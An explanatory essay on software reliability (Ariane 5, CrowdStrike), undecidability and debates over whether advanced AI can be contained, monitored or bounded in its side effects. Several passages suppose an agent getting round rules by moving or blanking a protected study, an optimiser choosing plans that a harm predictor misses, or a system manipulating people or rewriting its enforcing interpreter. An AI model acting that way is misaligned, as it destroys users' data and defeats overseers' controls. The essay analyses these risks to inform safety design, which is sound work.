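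Operating records can support a numerical claim, though a weaker one than the target. Suppose 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same software. Ten years without a software failure would give 150 million flight hours, enough to support a failure rate below about 2 per 100 million hours at 95% confidence. That limit is still 20 times the target of one in a billion. It also assumes that the software stayed the same, that later flights resemble earlier ones and that crews reported every failure.

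Trained crews, backup equipment and accident investigation all contribute to aviation's good safety record, so it is hard to say how much of it is due to DO-178C. The record also includes accidents that checking code against requirements would not have prevented. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software, working as designed, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

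### Ariane 5

Software released by careful organisations can have three kinds of fault. In a specification fault, the statement of what the software must do is wrong or incomplete. In an implementation fault, the code does not match the specification. In an interaction fault, components cause harm in combination even though each one does what it should.

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. That unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

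One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so engineers could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

The alignment code converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into 16 bits. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. A backup unit running the same software had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned too sharply and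 broke apart.

Engineers left out the protection deliberately. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and protected four of them to limit the load on the processor. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For Ariane 4, they were right about the horizontal speed. The partners on the project then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992, they also decided to use simulated units instead of real ones in the full flight simulations. The Board found that a test with realistic signals would have exposed the problem.

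The Ariane 5 failure is best classified as a specification fault, though the unprotected conversion could be called an implementation fault. The code did what the partners had agreed, and the supplier was following instructions when it made the processor shut down. The interaction with the main computer then turned a needless shutdown into the loss of the rocket. The Board blamed "specification and design errors".

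The accident also shows the limits of a good record and of redundancy. Ariane 4's successful flights were evidence about its own trajectory, but provided little evidence about a rocket that accelerated differently. The backup unit would have helped if a component had broken at random, but it could not protect against an error that both units shared. The Board found that the Ariane programme's culture was to plan only for random hardware failures.

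### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's product includes a "sensor" that watches each computer for attacks. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine.

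CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature the company added in February 2024, which detected a new type of attack by comparing activity on the computer with a list of patterns. A definition file specified 21 values for each comparison, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because the pattern for the 21st value was always a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never read that value. The update on 19 July contained a specific pattern for it. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of the 20 supplied values into memory it should not have read, and crashed the computer.

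Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The company's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position. A separate program validated each update, but it relied on the definition file and assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. The code that read the list did not check its length first. CrowdStrike also released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers.

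This was mainly an implementation fault, because the code did not match its own definition. The full analysis shows that the company's sensor had been faulty since February. The *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) makes the failure look like an interaction between two sound components, because it describes a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21. A proof of memory safety would have had to account for the read past the end of the list, whatever the update contained.

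The sensor's code did not change on the day of the crash. CrowdStrike describes the update as configuration data, and says that Microsoft's certification tests use the latest version of such files at the time of certification. Those tests could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote later. As with Ariane 5, a component that had worked well had to process an input it had never received before.

### When every component works

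Nancy Leveson, the engineer who tested the 27 versions with Knight, argues that many accidents happen without any component failing. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software both met their requirements. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as was normal for that design. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the lander had touched down, so the software switched off the engines too early.

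Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. She defines a failure as a component not performing the function its requirements specify, so a component that follows a bad requirement has not failed. High reliability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A chemical plant may reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxic ones, and an unreliable machine may be safe if it always stops when it breaks.

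Leveson says that accidents can happen without a failed component. Ariane 5 mostly supports this claim, because the inertial unit and its backup both shut down as specified, and more reliable versions would have done the same. CrowdStrike supports it much less, since the sensor did not do what its definition required. The validation program worked as its designers intended, and the update got through only because the validator and the sensor disagreed about the number of values, but fixing the sensor alone would have prevented the crash. This does not contradict Leveson, since she does not claim that every accident happens without a failed component.

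However, her definition counts almost any accident caused by a missing requirement as an interaction accident, because it judges each component only by the requirements it had. Someone else could say that the Mars lander's software had a faulty specification because it did not tell the software to ignore signals from high above the surface. Under either description, checking each component against its requirements would not have saved the lander.

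The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect each other quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that the only remedy Perrow considered was redundancy, which adds complexity, and that designers can often simplify a system or separate its parts. They attribute the safety of US air traffic control to such separation. Each controller handles their own sector, handovers between sectors follow strict rules, and wide gaps between aircraft leave time to correct mistakes. The system had also stayed essentially the same for 30 years.

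### What predictable software has in common

These cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest three conditions that make software easier to predict. Its scope is fixed, so past use resembles future use; it changes slowly enough for people to check each change; and people investigate its failures and correct the causes. Ariane 5 went outside the scope of its software, and CrowdStrike changed its product's behaviour faster than it tested the changes. After both failures, investigators could trace the error to particular code. CrowdStrike then added a check for the same mismatch, ran it on every other pattern type and found no more cases.

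An AI system can meet some of these conditions. A model that reads postcodes from envelopes has a narrow scope, and its owner can leave its weights unchanged for years. Running many copies also gathers evidence faster. If a company ran a million copies of an unchanged model for a month without a failure, it would have 730 million hours of experience, enough to support a failure rate below about 4 per billion hours. But the copies would share every weakness, so using one to back up another would give little more protection than Ariane 5's second unit did.

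General-purpose agents mostly lack a fixed scope, because they choose their commands as they work. Parnas's argument still applies to them even though the calculations inside a language model are largely continuous, because those calculations end in a choice between one command and another. A slight change in the wording of a request can change that choice.

AI systems also tend to change quickly. Developers often replace their models within months, and some agents change themselves between releases. Ordinary software can change quickly too, as the CrowdStrike update shows, but its engineers can usually see what changed by comparing the old and new code, whereas they would learn much less from comparing two sets of weights.

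People do investigate AI failures, and they can often find in the logs exactly which command caused the damage, as in Guillemot's case. Correcting the cause is harder. Parnas complained in 1985 that AI researchers built programs by adding a rule for each case the old rules had missed, and that "one never knows when the program will fail". He was writing about hand-written rules, but training a model on its latest mistake carries a similar risk. The administrator could show the agent a hundred examples of folders like "old_results" that it should have kept. She would then have to test it again to see whether it had learned the right lesson and what else had changed.

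## What undecidability rules out, for software and for AI

No program can inspect every possible script or agent and always report correctly whether it would ever delete a file outside the cache folder. If one could, the administrator could stop retesting. This result builds on a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936, which several writers have since used to argue that nobody can guarantee what an advanced AI will do.

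### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, given a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running it is not enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. Turing showed that no algorithm, meaning a procedure that always finishes with an answer, gets this right for every program and input. The proof is short:

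1. Suppose that `halts(p, x)` always finishes and correctly reports whether program p stops on input x.
2. Write a second program, `contrary(p)`, which first runs `halts(p, p)` to find out what p does when its input is its own text. If the answer is "stops", `contrary` loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", `contrary` stops.
3. Run `contrary` on its own text. Whatever `halts` reports about this case, `contrary` does the opposite, so `halts` is wrong.

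Computer scientists call a problem with no such algorithm undecidable. In 1953 Henry Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

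Deleting a file is a side effect, not part of the value a program returns, so the folder question needs its own proof. Suppose `stays_inside(q)` always finishes and correctly reports whether program q never deletes anything outside the cache folder.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program q. It first runs T on I inside a simulation, where T's commands cannot reach the real disk. If that ever finishes, q deletes "old_results", which is outside the folder.
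3. q deletes "old_results" if T stops on I, and deletes nothing if T runs forever.
4. `stays_inside(q)` therefore reveals whether T stops on I. Since this works for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This kind of proof is a reduction, and it works just as well if q sends an email or opens a valve instead.

The result rules out only a general method for confirming that a program will never delete an outside file. If q does delete one, anyone who runs a copy in a simulation will eventually see it happen. The proof also depends on there being no time limit. Whether q deletes the file within its first billion steps is decidable, because someone can run it for that many steps and check.

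Real computers also have limited memory. A program that uses M bits and receives no new input has at most 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it is in a loop and will never do anything new. Running it for that long is therefore enough to check everything it will ever do. With 20 bits, the check takes about a million steps. With a million bits, a tiny amount for a modern computer, the number of steps has about 300,000 digits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that the question becomes undecidable again if it covers finite machines of every size at once. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can tell whether a statement in first-order logic is true of every finite structure.

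### The case against containing a superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021). It describes a machine whose program, R, takes the state of the world, D, as input. To contain the machine, people would need a function `Harm(R, D)` that determines whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof that no such function exists has the same structure as the folder proof, with "harm humans" in place of "delete old_results".

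Containing even one machine can raise the general question about every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, and that the state of the world could include any program for it to simulate. Under that assumption, the inputs to a single R range over all programs. The server agent would be in a similar position if it ran every script it found on the disk.

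The definition of containment is the weaker part of the argument. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The proof rules out a strategy that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. It does not rule out a strategy that blocks every harmful action and some harmless ones too. The main question is how useful the machine would be under such a strategy.

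Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as software for scheduling trains, but argue that this cannot help with a machine that runs on a general-purpose language, has powerful sensors and works on problems such as epidemics and climate change. The seL4 kernel is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a program written in a general-purpose language can still be verified. Its developers wrote it in C, and their proof covers any requests other programs make of it.

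They also use the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. The goal is to find, among very simple theoretical computers of a given size, the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, the record for machines with five working states had run for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 other machines of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and checked the work with the proof assistant Coq. No general method can exist, so the participants needed different arguments for different groups of machines. With six states, whether at least one machine stops depends on an unsolved problem about numbers. Undecidability therefore didn't prevent proofs about particular programs, but a proof about any given program may be hard to find.

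### Yampolskiy and Landry

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) collects impossibility results from more than a dozen fields and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

One of his own arguments is that an AI cannot be under complete control because, if someone orders it to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. This paradox shows that no system can carry out every possible order, but it has little bearing on side effects, because a limit such as "delete nothing outside this folder" doesn't refer to itself. The server script could respond to "Disobey!" with an error message and leave every file alone.

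Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* repeats the paradox and defines complete control as being able to predict all of an AI's actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. These demands are separate, since an operating system can keep a script inside one folder without predicting which files the script will delete. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar mistake when it argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, yet people still prove things about some of the software on it.

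Yampolskiy's use of Rice's theorem is more careful. He concedes that AI safety researchers are "theoretically" correct that they can design a particular AI and need not deal with an arbitrary one. He doubts that this will happen. A leading machine learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people, he notes, while a safety workshop there draws up to 100. Even if each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the others, their share of the work is

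(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 10,000) ≈ 9%,

which he takes to leave a 91% chance that the first general AI will be an arbitrary one.

Workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build such a system or how. More importantly, ignoring safety doesn't make a program "arbitrary" in Rice's sense. The theorem rules out a single method that can check every program, but a particular carelessly built program may be easy or hard to check. Yampolskiy is right, however, that being able to choose a checkable design helps only if developers choose one.

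Forrest Landry, a philosopher, makes a stronger claim in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, an April 2023 interview. He argues that nobody can establish in the general case that an AI will be even 10% aligned with human interests over ten minutes, because of Rice's theorem. To ensure safety, people would have to know the system's inputs, model how it works, predict its outputs, compare them with a safety standard, and block the bad ones. Landry thinks they cannot do any of these well enough.

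Jim Rutt, the host, replied that engineers can't give an absolute guarantee for a bridge either, so they reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Landry answered that engineers have models that approximate how a bridge behaves, but no such models for AI.

Rice's theorem does not support that answer. The question covers only ten minutes, so someone with a copy of the system and the same inputs could run it for that long and see what it outputs.

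Rutt then suggested sending a language model a million test inputs and studying the results. This could support a statistical bound, which doesn't require a method that works for all programs. Landry broadly agreed, but warned that a system's outputs can start to affect its later inputs, which could make old tests misleading. For example, people publish what a language model writes, and developers then train the next model on it. This problem doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, and is part of Landry's wider argument about where self-sustaining AI ends up in the long run.

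### Choosing a program that can be checked

The main reply to all these arguments is that builders can choose a program they know how to verify, rather than having to verify whatever program they are given. Gumbau Mezquita's result is that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", but engineers routinely give up one of the three. They give up infallibility when they rely on testing, and tractability when they search every state of a machine.

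Type checkers and effect systems give up completeness, since they reject some harmless programs. For the clean-up job, a checker could accept a script only if every deletion in its text goes through one approved function, which refuses to delete any file outside the cache folder. This check takes a fraction of a second. The checker would also reject a script that used the ordinary delete command safely, so the programmer would have to rewrite a line.

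Another option is to make the programmer supply the proof. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, which lets a computer run a program from a stranger without trusting its author. On the server, it could work like this:

1. The administrator publishes a rule, such as "delete only files in the cache folder".
2. The author of a script sends the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
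3. The server works out from the code exactly which statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof step by step. If any step fails, the server refuses to run the script.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes. If someone alters the script on the way to the server, the old proof will usually fail the check, and if it passes, the altered script still obeys the rule. This would also suit an agent that writes its own tools, since the server wouldn't need to know how the agent came up with the code.

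Some safe programs have no proof of safety. If they all had one, an algorithm could take any program and alternate between running it for another step and checking the next possible proof. It would eventually find either a forbidden deletion or a proof of safety, and so decide the folder question, which no algorithm can do. A server that requires proofs will therefore always reject some safe programs, although programmers who write their code with a proof in mind may rarely write such a program.

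### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this reply to AI. They agree that no algorithm can decide, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned. But they argue that developers could start with a few components proven to have a property and combine them in ways that preserve it. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems with that property this way.

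Their main example is halting. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. A language model generates text in a loop, one piece at a time, and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside a further loop, which can also run forever. Melo and colleagues would guarantee halting with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

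They also suggest a softer method, which scores the system on the reward for what it achieves minus a penalty that grows with time. Eventually the penalty exceeds any possible reward, so continuing is no longer worthwhile. This works only if the system actually pursues that score, which is hard to prove of a learned component, whereas a counter in the harness would stop the agent whatever it was pursuing.

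Knowing that a program always halts makes the folder question decidable only if the inputs are also limited in size. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, deletes "old_results" if T has stopped by then, and otherwise does nothing. It halts on every input, but deciding whether any n leads to a deletion means deciding whether T halts on I, which is the halting problem. Even with a size limit, trying every input is infeasible, because a request of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

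Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned. An agent can delete a finished study in its first second and then halt. Halting isn't necessary for bounding side effects either, since an operating system's kernel runs indefinitely and a clean-up script could loop forever without changing anything outside its folder. The word "resolve" in their title is too strong, but their advice to design for a provable property from the start does not depend on halting.

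### When nobody chose the program

This reply seems not to apply to learning systems. Developers choose a model's structure, data and training method, but nobody chooses the resulting weights, and further learning may change them. One could therefore argue that a learning system is the general case.

This objection is partly right. Someone writing a script can structure it to make a proof easy, but training doesn't give us that option. If the system can also write and run programs, it could write the program q from the folder proof. But a program isn't undecidable just because it has no author. A trained network is one particular object, and each of its calculations is finite. The objection shows that a guarantee is more secure if it doesn't depend on the weights at all.

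Suppose the agent's model can act only through an interpreter, a small program that nobody changes after installation. The interpreter accepts two commands. One deletes a named file, provided that it is in the cache folder, and the other shows a line of text to the administrator. It ignores anything else. Let F be the set of files in the folder and Dₜ the set of files deleted after t commands. Then

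D₀ = ∅, and Dₜ₊₁ is either Dₜ or Dₜ ∪ {f} for some f in F.

At the start, nothing outside F is gone, and no command can change that, so Dₜ ⊆ F for every t. The argument does not depend on the model's weights, so it holds for a brilliant model, a broken one, and one that learns something new after every command. Rice's theorem does not rule out this guarantee because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, and every combination of this interpreter with a model has this property.

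Yampolskiy has accepted much of this point. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) write that his earlier proof and the one by Alfonseca and colleagues implicitly assume that the protections are part of the AI's own code, and so would not apply to protections in the environment where the AI runs. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also assume that a superintelligence could modify any software, so they want the protections to be physically separate from the main processor. The argument for the interpreter also depends on keeping it out of the agent's control, and fails if the agent can rewrite the interpreter or reach the disk some other way.

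The guarantee also depends on which commands the interpreter offers. If the administrator adds a "run this script" command and the script runs with all her permissions, the agent can delete anything she can. The guarantee still holds if the script runs in a process that can access only the cache folder.

With a bound this tight, the agent on the server from the first example could free 20 GB from the cache but would never reach the 50 GB it was asked for. It could also still delete the wrong files within the folder, or show the administrator the line "old_results is a duplicate", after which she might delete the study herself. Even if the interpreter limited the agent to reporting a single number, that number could be wrong and someone could act on it.

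Whether such a message does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so no theorem about programs settles the question. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that checks each output with a "judge" function and replaces any that it rejects, but they admit that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. One line is enough to define a judge for deleted files, but nobody has a definition for harm to people. To reach their result, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that somebody had already written perfectly reliable rules for preventing such harm.

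## Explicit and implicit constraints

The rule about deleted files is an explicit constraint, meaning that someone has stated it and a person or program checks or enforces it. The administrator also relies on implicit constraints, which nobody has stated or enforced. Some are expectations, some hold only because of circumstances, and some are patterns of behavior that a trained component learned from its data.

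She expects the clean-up to leave finished studies alone and not to start while the nightly backup is copying the same files. A colleague could check the script against these expectations in advance, but could not check the agent that way.

Circumstances limit both systems too. The script can't email anyone because the server has no mail program. The agent can't upload files because nobody has connected the server to the internet, and it does little damage per minute because a person must press a key to approve each command. If someone connects the server or switches on automatic approval, the corresponding limit disappears even though the agent and its instructions haven't changed. Ariane 5 lost a limit of this kind, since only Ariane 4's trajectory had kept the horizontal speed small enough for the software.

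A limit can also weaken without any visible change. OpenAI (2025) warned in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them used to approving everything. The administrator would then still press the key, but without reading the commands.

Finally, the agent may have learned to ask before deleting anything that looks like research. The script has no learned component, so it has no such habit.

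| Constraint | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The kernel blocks deletions outside the cache folder | The kernel blocks the same deletions |
| Expected | Does not run during the backup | Does not delete a finished study |
| Circumstantial | Sends no email, because the server has no mail program | Works slowly, because someone approves each command |
| Learned | None | Usually asks before deleting research data |

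The same limit may be explicit on one server and implicit on another. For example, a server's lack of network access is explicit if the administrator has set a firewall to block outgoing connections, but implicit if nobody has plugged in the cable.

Some limits fall in between, because someone has stated them but nothing enforces them. If a colleague leaves a note asking people to keep "old_results", the folder is safe only if those who read the note choose to follow it.

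### The frame problem

It is difficult to make every limit explicit. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of this problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. In one example, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To prove that the call would work, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

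Each action needs a statement for each fact it leaves unchanged, so n actions and m facts could require n × m statements. A server with 10 commands and a million files might need 10 million statements, nearly all to specify that a particular command doesn't affect a particular file. This is the frame problem, and separation logic's frame rule is named after it.

Logicians found ways to avoid the long list. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that needs only one statement for each kind of fact. For files, it looks like this:

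f exists after action a ⇔ a creates f, or f existed before a and a does not delete f.

Anything not listed as an effect of an action is assumed to stay the same. But someone must first list everything each action changes, including indirect effects. This is feasible for a file system, but much harder for the online shop that slows down when its resized pictures disappear.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted to state what stays the same when an agent acts. To control side effects, the administrator also has to state what should stay the same. She could try "change nothing except what the task requires", but she asked for 50 GB and the cache held only 20, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the task required deleting something else. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid harmless changes, since every command adds a line to the log and uses a little electricity. She needs a way to separate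 important changes from trivial ones. Some researchers try to do this with numerical penalties, while others want the agent to learn the difference.

### Dependence that nobody declared

People often don't know which limits they rely on until one disappears. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, including those its developers never promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law.

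For example, the clean-up script might happen to delete files in alphabetical order. A colleague writes a program that reads "z_summary.log" from the cache folder during the clean-up, which works because the script always deletes that file last. The administrator then makes the script faster by having it delete several files at once. The new script satisfies every stated requirement, but her colleague's program stops working.

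Something similar happened on Linux in 2010. Programmers are not supposed to use the C language's function for copying a block of memory when the old and new locations overlap. Doing so had often worked anyway, because the usual version copied from the beginning of the block to the end. When an update made the function copy backwards on some processors, the sound in Adobe's Flash Player became garbled. Adobe's code had broken the stated rule, but listeners would have seen the update as the cause.

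Developers can sometimes prevent such dependence by removing the regularity. The programming language Go does not guarantee the order in which a program goes through a table of data, so its designers randomized the order. A programmer who relies on a particular order will probably discover the mistake during testing.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning creates more of these hidden dependencies. A trained model mixes all its inputs together, so altering one can change how much the model relies on all the others. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, who then can't know what an improvement to the model will break.

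In one of their examples, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data during the transition. A model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody removes the code that fills them in, and the model gets worse. Nothing in the model's code shows that it needs the old numbers for those products.

Sculley and colleagues also point out that engineers can't just write a stricter interface, because they use machine learning precisely when they can't express the behaviour they want in ordinary code without relying on data. Their paper draws on experience at Google and doesn't measure how often such failures occur, but the mechanism is the same as in Hyrum's law, with the data as one more thing to depend on.

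### What training leaves undecided

A learned habit can also depend on chance. Suppose a model scores folders for deletion using two facts. Let a be 1 if nobody has opened the folder for a year, and let b be 1 if another copy exists. Otherwise each is 0. The model's score is

w·a + (1 − w)·b,

where training sets w to something between 0 and 1. If every old folder in the training data also had a second copy, and every recent one had none, then a always equals b and every value of w gives the same score. A test on more folders of the same kind can't tell these models apart either. But "old_results" is old and has no copy, so a = 1, b = 0 and its score is w. A model with w = 0.9 would delete the folder, and a model with w = 0.1 would keep it.

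Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and they tested for it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Their experiments had three steps:

1. Train the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things such as the model's initial weights.
2. Check that the resulting models do about equally well on ordinary test data.
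3. Give them "stress tests", which measure something that matters in use but that the ordinary test doesn't cover, and see how far the models differ.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier. Accuracy barely varied between copies on ordinary test images, but it varied more than ten times as much on pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease in photographs differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Language models differed in how heavily they relied on gender stereotypes. The researchers found similar problems in models for medical records and genetics.

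The spread was small on some stress tests, so training does settle many habits that nobody asked for. A small spread isn't reassuring by itself, because all the copies may share a flaw. These models classified or predicted things rather than acting on a server. Still, the result suggests that an agent's habit of asking before it deletes research could differ between two versions with identical test scores, if neither the training nor the tests depended on it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the habits that matter and testing for each one, which turns some implicit constraints into explicit tests.

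### Why lists of rules run out

The administrator could instead give the agent a list of rules. Suppose the first is "never delete a file outside the cache folder". An agent looking for another 30 GB could move "old_results" into the cache folder and delete it there. If she forbids moving files, the agent could replace the study with an empty file of the same name. An agent could do this without trying to evade the rules, just by searching for a plan that reaches the target and breaks none of them.

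She can close each gap when she notices it, but an agent with a general command line can destroy a file in more ways than she can list. Listing what the agent may do, as the two-command interpreter does, is safer because it also forbids the commands nobody thought of.

Rules can also be too strict. "Never delete anything a person made" would protect the study, but also thousands of abandoned drafts. The administrator would want exceptions, each with its own conditions.

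Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, that rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. But they often fail to cover unforeseen situations and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic therefore prefers to cultivate judgment in most cases and keeps a short list of things Claude should never do. It thinks rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences or individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Irreversible deletion will sometimes be such a case.

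### Learning what people would reject

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that an agent learn which side effects people would object to. The agent would avoid a change if it predicted that a person would call the change problematic. Its designers would not have to list the forbidden changes, but they would have to give the agent enough information to predict people's judgments. Christiano debated this proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Low impact*, an article about designing AI systems that change little beyond their task.

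Such an agent doesn't need to understand fully what people value. Suppose it can recognise only big changes, and 1% of big changes destroy something important. It can then treat every big change as having a 1% chance of doing so. If deleting a study would lose 500 hours of work, deleting a large folder without asking loses 5 hours on average, while asking takes a minute, so the agent should ask. Christiano concludes that a reasonable learner, used properly, would do at least as well as an agent first taught an explicit measure of impact. He adds that learning has a better record than hand-written solutions, fits existing systems more easily, and avoids the need for a neat definition of low impact, which he doubts exists.

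Yudkowsky's first worry is about false alarms. He imagines ten human checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a daily total of 440. If the agent flags thousands of possible problems and the catastrophic one is 1,000th on the list, nobody will look at it before the agent acts. A predictor sensitive enough to catch every disaster may flag far too much, because it lacks the information to tell a disaster from a routine change.

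His deeper objection is that nobody would know what the predictor had learned. It might have learned a definition of "problematic" that matches people's judgments on every training example but fails when the agent gains new options. A planner makes this worse because it searches for plans that score well. Suppose the server agent considers 10,000 plans, and 1,000 of them would destroy something important. A predictor that catches 99% of the harmful plans and never raises a false alarm still clears 10 of them. If the agent chose at random among the cleared plans, it would pick a harmful one about once in 900 times. But if it chose the cleared plan that frees the most space, it could pick a harmful one almost every time, because plans that delete valuable data often free more space.

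Yudkowsky would therefore look for an understandable core to "low impact" and build it into the training explicitly, so that people could judge how it would carry over to new situations. Christiano accepts that the main change to worry about is the move from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, but he thinks which parts will be hard to learn is an empirical question. Yudkowsky fears that the evidence will come too late, because a predictor may work well until an agent is powerful enough to exploit its errors.

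Language models have since supported part of Christiano's case. They can usually explain why someone might object to deleting the only copy of a study, although nobody gave them a definition of "important". But Christiano's calculation covers changes that resemble the ones the predictor learned from, while Yudkowsky worries about plans selected by a powerful optimiser. Good performance on ordinary requests provides little evidence about those plans.

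### Many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, thinks the trouble comes from giving any single rule or goal too much power. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacked the scenario in which an AI told to make people happy puts them all on a pleasure drug. An AI clever enough to do this, he argued, would also know that people object and that its plan conflicts with nearly everything else it knows about happiness. It would go ahead only if its designers made it treat one line of code as infallible.

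Loosemore proposed instead that behaviour should emerge from a huge number of weak constraints, none of them decisive. A plan to delete "old_results" might fit "the folder is old" and "the user wants space", but conflict with "people keep results for a reason", "there is no other copy" and hundreds of similar considerations. The system settles on the option that best satisfies the constraints as a whole, so one mistaken constraint can't do much damage. He expected such a system to consult people before forcing anything on them, and to drop a plan if anyone objected.

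A simple majority vote shows why this is attractive. Suppose 101 constraints are each wrong about a plan 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least 51 are wrong is less than one in a billion. But if they were all learned from data in which old folders were never needed, they could all be wrong about "old_results". Knight and Leveson found that even programmers working separately made some of the same mistakes, and there is much less reason to expect independence from constraints that a system learns from one set of data.

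A critic raised this point in an online debate about Loosemore's paper and said he did not expect the errors to be independent. He also warned that a system's concept of "giving people a choice" could match the human one in every familiar case but differ in a strange one. A system looking for plans that people would approve of might find ways to manipulate them. Loosemore replied that manipulation would conflict with many of the system's other constraints, and that concepts built from many weak constraints tend to converge in different minds. He offered no proof of this convergence, and his reply works only if the other constraints correctly identify manipulation.

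Loosemore conceded that his approach rules out mathematical guarantees of correct behaviour. He thought such a system might still be far more reliable than one that engineers could verify. That is possible, but people would have to establish it by testing, which can miss rare failures.

### Written rules that training instils

AI companies now combine several of these ideas by writing down how a model should treat side effects and then training it to behave that way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, and it should prefer actions it can undo, minimising and disclosing irreversible ones.

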